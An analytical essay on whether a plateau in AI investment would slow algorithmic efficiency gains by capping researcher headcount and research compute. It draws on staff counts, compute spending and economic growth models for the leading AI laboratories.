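# Would a funding plateau slow algorithmic progress in AI by capping researcher numbers and research budgets?

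## What does the argument claim?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall, over time, in the computing power, or "compute", needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on data. Developers have made AI more capable both by buying far more compute and by learning to get more out of each unit of it. Many forecasters expect algorithmic progress to continue even if spending on compute slows. Others argue that the same investment boom pays for both, so a levelling-off of investment would slow both.

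The usual measure of algorithmic progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a laboratory uses 300 units of compute this year to train a model that passes a certain set of exams. A year later, with better methods, it trains an equally good model with 100 units, so efficiency has tripled. The laboratory can use less compute, or it can use 300 units again and get a model that would have taken 900 units with the earlier methods. Those 900 units are its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

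In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimates that developers use about four times as much training compute each year and that each unit becomes about three times as effective, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. (Todd uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) The threefold figure is more a convention than a measurement. A researcher writing for Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI trends, thinks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2x to 50x a year. He also thinks "algorithmic progress" is a slight misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data, and that "software progress" is the broader term that includes data.

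These gains come from research effort, which has three parts. The first is the researchers and engineers who look for better methods. The second is experimental compute, the computing power used to test their ideas in trial training runs rather than in the final run of a released model. The third and newest is research inference, the computing power used to run AI systems that write code, set up experiments or read results. All three cost money, and both kinds of compute draw on the same stock of chips as the final training runs.

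### Why software might take over from chips

An earlier report by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave three reasons not to expect purchases of compute to keep growing severalfold every year: training is expensive, the supply of AI chips is limited, and training very large models causes data congestion between processors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds another reason. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait before new compute comes into use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035.

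The natural reply is that better software can make up for limits on compute. CSET's analysts made this argument, expecting developers to rely less on compute and more on efficient hardware and algorithms. The idea reached a wide public in early 2025, when R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suddenly became popular. DeepSeek had built R1 on its earlier V3 model, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B and was trained on roughly a tenth of the compute behind comparable systems. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would soon need fewer chips.

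By Todd's round numbers, if training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept growing 3x a year, effective compute would still triple annually, a 243-fold increase over five years. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, AI would keep about 44 percent of its former pace. This reply depends on whether efficiency really would keep growing at 3x even with compute frozen.

### The counter-argument

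The case against runs in four steps, and each could fail in its own way.

1. Efficiency rose quickly because research effort rose quickly. Laboratories put more people and more experimental compute to work each year, and that growth produced the gains. The claim is false if the gains came from somewhere else. Epoch AI's newsletter offers two candidates, better data and a handful of older inventions whose benefit increases with the size of the training run. Neither gives much comfort to an optimist. Companies now spend billions on data, so a plateau could squeeze that too. And if the benefit of the older inventions depends on scale, then a halt in compute growth would slow software directly, whatever happened to staff numbers.

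2. The investment boom paid for the growth in research effort. This is false if the growth would have happened anyway, for instance out of the profits of $50–100 billion a year that companies like Google, Microsoft and Meta earn. Cause may also run the other way. Epoch AI argued after the DeepSeek episode that a better algorithm usually makes a large training run more worthwhile and so attracts money. Investment and efficiency could therefore climb together even if investment had done little to raise efficiency.

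3. If investment levels off, research effort stops growing fast. A funding plateau is a period in which the money invested in AI stops growing fast; it may still creep upwards, stay flat or fall, and the claim is safest for a fall. It is false if laboratories protect research by cutting something else, or if customers take over from investors. Todd puts the revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion a year and rising. Flat budgets also stretch further over time, because chips improve. He assumes efficiency gains of 30 percent a year for the chips, so a fixed sum would go on buying more experimental compute. And AI systems might do the work of the researchers whom nobody hired.

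4. Once research effort stops growing fast, efficiency slows down as well, and software cannot replace hardware scaling. This step depends on improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If next year's tripling took no more work than last year's, a laboratory of constant size could go on tripling its efficiency indefinitely, and the conclusion would not follow.

### A level of effort and a growing one

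The argument is that when research funding stops growing, a laboratory's research can continue but slow down, even if the laboratory keeps all its staff and chips.

In a toy model of this argument, efficiency doubles each time the total research a laboratory has done doubles. The laboratory starts with 1,000 researcher-years of past work and employs 1,000 researchers in year 1. It doubles its staff annually for three years, then either continues doubling or holds its staff constant.

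| Year | Researchers, hiring continues | Efficiency gain in the year | Researchers, hiring stops after year 3 | Efficiency gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2x | 1,000 | 2x |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2x | 2,000 | 2x |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2x | 4,000 | 2x |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2x | 4,000 | 1.5x |
| 5 | 16,000 | 2x | 4,000 | 1.33x |
| 6 | 32,000 | 2x | 4,000 | 1.25x |
| 7 | 64,000 | 2x | 4,000 | 1.2x |

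In year 7, the laboratory that stopped hiring has four times the staff it had in year 1, but its efficiency rises by only a fifth, where it once doubled. By then it has accumulated 20,000 researcher-years of work, so another 4,000 adds only a fifth to the total. Progress never stops in this model, but it continues to slow every year after the drop in year 4.

More productive research would not remove the effect. If efficiency quadrupled, instead of doubling, with each doubling of total research, the growing laboratory would gain 4x a year, while the one that stopped hiring would gain 2.25x in year 4 and 1.44x in year 7. Both would move faster than when efficiency only doubled, but in logarithmic terms the laboratory that stopped hiring would again fall to about a quarter of its old pace by year 7.

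The reasoning comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, new ideas may get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a steady rate of discovery takes a growing research effort. People who apply the model to AI treat algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas.

### Who has made the argument

Todd's essay for 80,000 Hours, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, contains most of the argument. He writes that a constant rate of algorithmic progress "ultimately requires an exponentially growing research workforce", and that slower growth in compute will also slow algorithmic progress because researchers can run fewer experiments. He roughly estimates that progress that used to take two years would probably take three to five if only compute growth slows, and might take five to seven if growth in the research workforce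 also slows dramatically. He does not show how he gets from the first range to the second.

He thinks AI revenue could pay for the next rounds of scaling, though, and worries more about limits on chip factories, electricity and the number of people able to do the research. In his view, the workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade, but the talent pool will start to run short in the early 2030s. A funding plateau would bring the same slowdown sooner and for a different reason.

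Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting researchers. He argues that most important software innovations take experimental compute to discover and then work only at large scale, so he sees "no reason to expect 'software progress' to continue at anything like current rates" once compute scaling becomes the bottleneck. He expects the industry's revenue growth to slow, and cites the internet companies of the 1990s, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average until the dot-com boom ended and then grew about ten times more slowly. He calls his arguments against a software-driven acceleration not very strong, and gives about a 10 percent chance that within a decade algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles.

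Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most formal treatment in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They adapt Jones's model to forecast the length of tasks AI agents will be able to complete. In their main version, experimental compute is the only input to research, so after a short adjustment the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. In an appendix that adds human researchers, they note that this result still holds if labour slows at a similar rate to compute, which they consider plausible because one underlying investment process drives both.

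That remark states the argument's second and third steps in one sentence, without data. A commenter on Todd's Substack newsletter explains the idea more fully, reasoning that growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field drives both compute and algorithms. In the commenter's view, a burst AI bubble would break the growth in investment and "probably" the growth in people, and so would slow the technology much more than the end of the dot-com boom slowed the internet. The claim about difficulty therefore has a worked-out economic model behind it, while these writers make the claim that staff and chips depend on the same money only in an aside in an appendix and a comment under a newsletter. That second claim seems plausible, since companies pay for both, but none of these works tests it.

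### The main opposing view

The strongest disagreement is over whether AI systems could take over the work of AI researchers, which would let a laboratory expand its research effort without hiring. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the first systems able to fully automate AI development produce dramatically better ones within months, "even with fixed computing power". Forethought acknowledges two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of models could take months to train. It considers workarounds plausible because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past.

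Todd holds this view while also warning about the workforce. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, he estimated that once an AI agent can do a researcher's job, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, which would multiply the research workforce by about 1,000. Efficiency gains usually reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, so the same chips could run more AI researchers every year with no new investment.

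Erdil doubts that this would be enough. He argues that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, and that even a vast increase in thinking would soon be limited by the shortage of experimental compute and real-world data. The dispute is partly about whether thinking can substitute for experiments. It is also about timing, because automated researchers who arrive after a plateau begins could not prevent the slowdown, though they might still end it. Todd describes a race between AI's ability to contribute to research and the supply of human researchers, and expects the outcome to become clear between about 2028 and 2032.

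## How fast has the number of AI researchers grown?

The argument rests on the assumption that laboratories have far more people doing research each year. Companies sometimes disclose their total staff but almost never how many of them do research, and the two numbers can grow at very different rates.

### Staff counts since 2022

Some of the best early figures come from The Information, a technology news site. During 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Smaller AI companies also hired quickly. Cohere, which builds language models, grew from 150 people to 275, and the video company Synthesia from 139 to 300. The Information found the hiring unsurprising given how much money these companies had raised. But hiring was only loosely related to funding, since Synthesia had raised $156 million and OpenAI $11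 billion, and both roughly doubled their staff.

The firmest recent figure comes from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or growth of 2.7x a year.

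Anthropic's revenue figures give a rough headcount for the date in between, September 2025. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the latest twelve months and $1.4 million over the twelve before. Revenue in the earlier period was about $2.7 billion, which implies roughly 1,950 employees. Anthropic's staff therefore grew at an annual rate of about 2.6x in the first nine months of 2025 and 2.7x over the following year, with no sign of a slowdown.

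The 2025 figures for the other two laboratories are less reliable. Market-research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach estimate that OpenAI had about 7,400 people, Google DeepMind 6,700 and Anthropic 2,300, but they rarely explain how they count. Their figure for Anthropic is nearly a fifth higher than Anthropic's own revenue data imply.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Basis |
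|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | about 190 | – | Implied by a growth figure from Contrary Research |
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | – | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | – | The Information |
| End of 2024 | – | 940 | – | Anthropic's filing, via IBTimes UK |
| September 2025 | – | about 1,950 | – | Arithmetic from Mint's figures |
| About September 2025 | 7,400 | 2,300 | 6,700 | Market-research firms |
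| 30 September 2026 | – | 5,300 | – | Anthropic's filing, via IBTimes UK |

The table's first row comes from Contrary Research, an investor's research page, which lists Anthropic at 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471 percent since 2022. That implies about 190 people in 2022, more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023. Both figures can be right only if Anthropic lost more than half its staff in between, and nobody has suggested that it did.

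OpenAI's size in 2026 is harder to establish. The market-research count of 7,400 employees in autumn 2025 is probably too high, because the company reportedly planned to have only 8,000 by the end of 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

Whether OpenAI met the hiring target is not public. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, as the Turkish broadcaster NTV noted that December in *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), so it has not had to publish a headcount. NTV also relayed American press reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed between September and the end of November, at about 20 percent below an internal target, and that its president had asked staff to favour projects that pay off within about six months. These are poor conditions for a hiring drive, but they do not show that OpenAI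 dropped the plan.

### Why the growth rates disagree

Estimates based on press reports and market research put annual staff growth at 1.7x to 2.0x for OpenAI, 2.4x to 3x for Anthropic and about 1.4x for Google DeepMind. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods and use different sources.

Anthropic's measured growth rate depends on the period chosen. Its staff grew about 3.5x in 2023, about 3.1x in 2024 and 2.7x a year since then. The average is 3.0x a year from the start of 2023 to September 2026, but 2.7x if measured only from the end of 2024. Starting from Contrary Research's figure for 2022 and stopping in 2025 gives less than 2x a year if the interval is close to three years. The starting point matters a lot because young companies grow fastest in percentage terms.

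Estimates of OpenAI's growth rate vary mainly by source, because nobody has a reliable recent count of its staff. Its staff roughly doubled between February and late 2023, or around 2.5x a year. Market-research series that go back to 2015 give about 2.0x a year, and press reports and company statements give about 1.7x. Growing from 770 people in late 2023 to 8,000 by December 2026 would have required about 2.1x a year.

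Epoch AI's database of AI companies' finances and staff uses public reports instead of commercial databases and aims to count full-time, permanent employees. Epoch warns that individual figures "should not be considered completely reliable". The reports also come out late and lack exact dates. Moving an undated annual figure from the middle of the year to another month can change the calculated growth rate by as much as 0.4x a year, more than the gap between 1.7x and 2.0x.

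Some estimates of current staff are projections from past growth. For a chart of revenue per employee, Epoch AI had no recent staff counts for OpenAI or Anthropic, so it assumed that each had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. That is reasonable for a chart about revenue, but a growth rate calculated from those estimates would only reproduce the assumption.

DeepMind's 1.4x comes from few data points, half of them from one source, and it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, Epoch AI began counting the combined division. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work, but the people who do that work for DeepMind may be elsewhere in Google and go uncounted, as may some Google employees who work on AI. DeepMind also started out far larger than Anthropic,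 so the same number of hires is a much smaller percentage increase.

Anthropic's 2.7x is the best supported of these rates. OpenAI's true rate is probably close to 2x, and DeepMind's is a rough guess. All three are fast for a company. DeepMind stayed in the leading group despite its slower growth, which is some evidence that a laboratory can keep up without doubling its staff every year.

### How many of them do research?

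An AI lab with a successful product needs salespeople, lawyers, accountants and engineers who keep the product running. These employees add to headcount without directly improving algorithms, so researchers may become a smaller share of staff even as their number rises.

Job advertisements give the best public hint of the split between research and other staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the leading laboratories' open roles by type in March 2026. Research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs, which the paper calls "go-to-market" roles, had risen over the previous year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both. Much of the increase came from roles for technical staff who help customers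 use AI.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job advertisements describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff, and that one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. FirstIn, a small service that tracks job boards, reports in *OpenAI hiring trends* that OpenAI had 749 open roles in August 2026, including one for a safety researcher that had been open for more than three years. OpenAI may keep the listing up to collect applications, or it may be unable to fill the job.

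Laboratories may also recruit researchers without advertising. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* counted only seven research postings at OpenAI for ten named research teams. The writer suggests that the teams are full, that OpenAI hires researchers privately, or that the company has moved from research to selling products, and leans towards the last explanation because OpenAI was advertising 31 jobs for product engineers. Private recruitment seems at least as likely, since companies approach well-known researchers directly.

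Job categories also overlap. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring for several teams that build reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. That work improves models whether or not the job title includes "research". An engineer who makes experiments run faster also contributes to algorithmic progress. The 12 and 7 percent figures therefore underestimate the share of hiring that serves research.

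Even so, the mix of new hires has a large effect on a company growing this fast. Anthropic grew from about 1,950 to 5,300 employees in the year to September 2026, a net gain of about 3,350. If 12 percent of them were researchers, as in the March postings, and no researchers left, Anthropic gained about 400 researchers. How fast its research staff grew then depends on how many researchers it already had, which it does not disclose.

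| Assumed research share in September 2025 | Researchers then | Researchers a year later | Growth in researchers | Growth in all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent | 230 | 640 | 2.7x | 2.7x |
| 25 percent | 490 | 890 | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| 40 percent | 780 | 1,180 | 1.5x | 2.7x |

Anthropic began as a research group and later built a sales force, so it probably started nearer the bottom of the table than the top. If so, its research staff grew at 1.5x to 1.8x a year, not far above DeepMind's 1.4x. Much of the apparent gap between the two laboratories would then come from growth in Anthropic's sales and support staff, since DeepMind leaves selling to Google's existing sales staff.

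Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* dataset may offer better evidence on the trend. It now includes a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings, which can show whether research is shrinking as a share of openings, but not how many researchers the companies employ. The rise in sales roles doesn't prove that research hiring fell. At Anthropic, all other categories together dropped from 83 to 69 percent of openings, but research's share may have held steady.

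Headcount also leaves out work done by AI systems, including agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* gives OpenAI's own measure of agents' work in September 2026. The measure counts effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that engineers at Anthropic now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI-written code than writing code line by line. Headcount is a fair guide to research labour for the years up to 2024, but a poor one by late 2026.

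### The field outside the laboratories

Efficiency gains also come from universities, chip companies and smaller developers, so growth at three laboratories may be faster or slower than growth across the whole field. Researchers usually measure the field by counting papers, conference submissions or new doctorates, none of which is a count of the people doing useful research.

Paper counts leave out work that laboratories keep secret, and this omission grows as competition makes companies less willing to publish. They also include thousands of papers that apply AI to other subjects and don't reduce the cost of training. If each researcher writes more papers, perhaps with help from a language model, the count rises without any new researchers.

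Conference submissions have the same faults, and they can also count one piece of work several times because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference. The total also depends on where researchers prefer to publish. A student who would once have sent a paper to a statistics journal may now prefer an AI conference.

The number of new doctorates is a better measure of trained supply because it counts people. But it covers only new graduates, not the total workforce, and it leaves out the many engineers at AI companies without doctorates. It also lags badly because a doctorate commonly takes about five years, so someone who began one in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, will typically finish around 2027.

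Academic research has almost certainly grown more slowly than the laboratories. To match Anthropic's growth of 2.7x a year, university research groups would need twenty times as many people after three years, along with the supervisors, offices and grants to support them. Some of the laboratories' growth has also come from hiring university researchers, which does not increase the world's number of researchers.

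An AI professor who moves to a laboratory does not add to the number of AI researchers, but the move may still increase research effort because the professor gains access to far more computing power. Such moves cannot keep increasing research effort for long, because the supply of professors is limited. Growth in laboratory headcount therefore overstates the growth in the number of people working on AI, and probably understates the growth in the number who can test ideas at the largest scale.

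### How long could the growth last?

Laboratories already compete for the same people. Fortune (2025) described rivals using very high pay and strict noncompete clauses to try to keep researchers. It cited a report by the venture-capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and increasingly so. Some of Anthropic's growth therefore came from its competitors, so adding up the three laboratories' new hires would count some people twice.

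Pay has followed the same trend. Anthropic's quarterly personnel costs rose about 3.5x in a year, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, while its staff grew about 2.7x. The comparison is rough, and stock awards make up nearly two-thirds of those costs.

Many people want to work at AI labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 51 percent of requests for company-specific coaching at Interviewing.io, a firm that prepares candidates for technical interviews. These candidates are mostly software engineers, not researchers, and the labs would not necessarily hire them. Still, the labs do not seem to be short of applicants.

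The harder limit on growth is the quality of researchers. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. According to Contrary Research, he said that "talent density beats talent mass" and that Anthropic had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn quickly. Hiring physicists is evidence against a strict talent limit, because it means that a laboratory can recruit people who never trained in AI. After the slowdown, Anthropic's staff still grew 2.7x per year, a little below the pace of 2023 and 2024.

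Fast hiring may also noticeably reduce the research a laboratory gets out of each person, at least until the newcomers settle in. New staff need training from experienced colleagues, who then have less time for their own research. If a laboratory's staff grows 2.7x a year and nobody leaves, 63 percent of employees have been there for less than a year, compared with 29 percent at 1.4x a year.

Continuing Anthropic's rate of 2.7x to 2030 shows where the difficulty begins. The last column assumes that 12 percent of staff are researchers throughout.

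| 30 September | Staff | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5,300 | 640 |
| 2027 | 14,300 | 1,700 |
| 2028 | 38,600 | 4,600 |
| 2029 | 104,000 | 12,500 |
| 2030 | 282,000 | 33,800 |

By 2030 Anthropic would be larger than Microsoft, which had about 228,000 employees in 2025. That seems unlikely, though companies of that size exist. It seems harder to find nearly 34,000 researchers of the quality Anthropic wants while several competitors try to do the same. If Anthropic instead grew at DeepMind's 1.4x, it would have about 20,000 employees in 2030, and the supply of people would hardly limit its growth.

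How soon the supply runs out depends on how many suitable people exist, which nobody knows. If the laboratories employ 1 percent of them today, the pool grows by 10 percent a year and the laboratories' research staff grows 2.7x a year, they would have hired everyone in just over five years, around the end of 2031. If they already employ 5 percent, it would take a little over three years. These percentages are only illustrations, so they can't date a talent shortage precisely, but they make Todd's expectation of one in the early 2030s plausible. If research staff grows 1.5x a year instead, which may be closer to the truth, the supply would last about fifteen years in the 1 percent case.

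Money would probably run short first at the faster rate. Anthropic's personnel costs were about $322,000 per employee in the latest quarter. At that cost per person, employing 282,000 people would cost about $360 billion a year, roughly ten times the company's revenue over the past year.

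## How fast has research spending grown, and what does it buy?

Leading labs now spend far more on compute than on people, and their compute spending is growing faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These totals are a poor measure of research because they include the cost of running models for customers, which does not contribute to algorithmic progress. They can also rise when prices go up, even if a laboratory buys no more than before.

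### The compute bill since 2023

Epoch AI counts what a company pays each year to use compute, but not the upfront cost of building data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the annual bill is a fair guide to how much compute they get as long as prices hold steady.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts to sell shares. It spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the second-quarter bill was four times that of a year earlier.

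The quarterly figures show growth in compute spending speeding up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute at $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion that quarter and $3.4 billion the quarter before. The third-quarter bill, from unaudited accounts, was about 1.8 times the second's, whereas steady growth of 4x a year would give 1.4 times.

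OpenAI has published no accounts, so its figures come from press reports and testimony. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information and the New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on all compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. In September, Epoch AI still described the $50 billion as a commitment. The flat autumn revenue reported by NTV makes that spending a little less certain.

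| Period | Anthropic, all compute | Anthropic, research | OpenAI, all compute | OpenAI, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | about $2.5 billion | – | $5.8 billion | $4–5 billion |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | about $4.1 billion | $16 billion | – |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.9 billion | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | – | – | – |
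| All of 2026 | – | – | $50 billion (planned) | – |

Anthropic's 2024 total is an inference from Epoch AI's remark that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's that year. The 2025 research figure comes from Epoch AI, which drew on The Information's report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference. The sum, $6.8 billion, is close enough to the $7.3 billion in the prospectus to make the split believable.

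### Separating research from customers

Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose the split between uses. To estimate the split, Tom's Hardware started with the total and subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

That remainder grew 4.9x, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3x. The assumption about free access hardly matters, because counting all free access as research would raise the growth only to 5.0x. A more serious problem is that the "research" figure includes other internal use, such as a lawyer at Anthropic asking Claude to summarise a contract. Still, Anthropic's research compute bill almost certainly grew faster than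 its total compute bill, and research took about two-thirds of compute in 2026, up from about half in 2025.

The share of OpenAI's compute bill that goes to research may have fallen instead, though nobody outside the company can tell. It was roughly three-quarters in 2024. If that share holds and OpenAI spends the full $50 billion in 2026, its research bill will have grown about 2.7x a year since 2024. If the share falls to half because ChatGPT needs more chips, the research bill will have grown about 2.2x a year. Both rates are well below Anthropic's, but Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

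A company's total expenses are an even worse guide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months. About $4.4 billion of the increase was compute. Another $2 billion was an accounting charge for matching employees' charitable donations, which bought no research.

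### What a research budget contains

A research budget pays for staff, experimental compute, final training runs, research inference and data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list how laboratories divide research spending among these inputs as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask companies to publish the breakdown. Until they do, estimates have to rely on fragmentary evidence.

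Research staff used to account for a large share of the cost of developing AI models. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that share at 29 to 49 percent for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting stock awards.

Anthropic's recent accounts suggest a much smaller share for staff. Its 5,300 employees cost about $322,000 each per quarter, or about $1.7 billion in total, while compute costs nearly $10 billion. Staff therefore make up about 15 percent of the two combined, and most employees are not researchers.

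Researchers' share of research spending depends on how many researchers Anthropic has and what it pays them. Suppose two-thirds of its third-quarter compute spending, or $6.6 billion, went to research. If 12 percent of staff are researchers earning the average salary, they cost about $200 million, or 3 percent of research spending. If a quarter of staff are researchers earning three times the average, they cost about $1.3 billion, or 16 percent. Even the higher share is about half the low end of Cottier's range.

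Staff's share of research spending fell because compute spending grew faster than payroll for several years. Laboratories now spend most of their research budgets on chips, so a cut would mostly reduce chip spending unless a laboratory protected it by dismissing many people.

**Experiments and final runs.** Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $500 million of its roughly $5 billion in 2024 research compute, or 10 percent, on final training runs. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, basic research and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by models. The estimate counts the final run of each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5.

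The estimate has weak points. Epoch AI warns that the spending figures rest on The Information's projections, and that it is unclear what OpenAI meant by the separate $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread that cost over several years in its accounts, so it paid more in cash, which presumably explains why the total is "around $5 billion" when $3 billion and $1 billion add up to $4 billion. The method also counts a run as final only if it produced a released model, so if OpenAI trained a large model and then abandoned it, the whole cost would appear as research. The spending covers 2024 and the models run into 2025, so the periods don't quite match.

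None of these problems is likely to raise the 10 percent figure to 50. But the estimate covers only OpenAI in 2024, so Epoch AI later extended the work to Chinese developers. It also pointed out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A rival's low training bill is therefore poor evidence that research has become cheap.

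Because final runs take a small share of research compute, a laboratory with a flat budget could also scale up its models once with a modest cut to its other research, but a second time would leave little compute for that research. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute and spends 10 on final runs and 90 on everything else. Tripling the final runs to 30 units would cut everything else from 90 units to 70, a loss of 22 percent. Tripling them again would bring them to 90 units and leave 10 for everything else.

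Research inference is the fastest-growing part of the budget and the hardest to estimate. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months.

OpenAI did not give the share itself. Since the share rose a hundredfold and cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would barely affect the rest of the budget, but a rise from 0.3 to 30 percent would take almost a third of the chips away from other research unless the total grew enough to make up for it. OpenAI also did not say how much useful research came out of the code.

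Epoch AI separately found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That rate is fairly close to the 2.2x a month implied by 100-fold growth in six months, although the 100-fold figure tracks a share and Epoch AI's tracks a sum.

Epoch valued the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay, which can be far above the cost of the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI's margins are similar, $1 million of agent use at those prices takes perhaps $150,000 of compute. The same caution applies to Rai's report that Anthropic's internal use of Claude is worth more each month than what the company pays its employees.

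Laboratories use chips to generate synthetic data, so some data spending is already counted as compute spending. The rest goes to outside suppliers who pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write questions, example answers and practice tasks. Two of the largest suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year by 2025. Their combined revenue was less than a tenth of the $23 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on compute that year. This comparison is rough, since the two suppliers have other customers and the laboratories have other suppliers.

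Data of this kind is mostly other people's working time, so its price moves with wages. The same is true of researchers but not of chips, and this difference matters a lot when converting spending into research effort.

### Price and quantity

Spending on any input is its price multiplied by the quantity bought. If growth rates are expressed as natural logarithms, they simply add up:

growth in spending = growth in price + growth in quantity

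Research effort corresponds to the quantity of inputs that spending buys. When input prices rise, spending grows faster than effort, so using spending to measure effort overstates how much work laboratories did.

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each, for a wage bill of $500 million. A year later, it employs 1,500 at $1 million each, for a wage bill of $1.5 billion. Spending on researchers has tripled, but headcount has grown by only half because pay has doubled. In natural logarithms, spending grew by 1.10, of which 0.69, or nearly two-thirds, came from higher pay and 0.41 from added researchers.

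The higher pay may have attracted better researchers. A laboratory that doubles its offers can recruit people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and if they are twice as productive, its research effort grows by more than its headcount. But if every laboratory doubles its offers, the same researchers earn twice as much, and the field gains only the people drawn in from other work, such as physicists and software engineers.

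Much of the bidding since 2025 looks like the second case. When Meta decided in 2025 to catch up in frontier AI, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages." A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta for several times the pay raises the industry's research spending without adding to its number of researchers. If OpenAI then raises the pay of those who stayed, spending rises again and the number of researchers still doesn't change.

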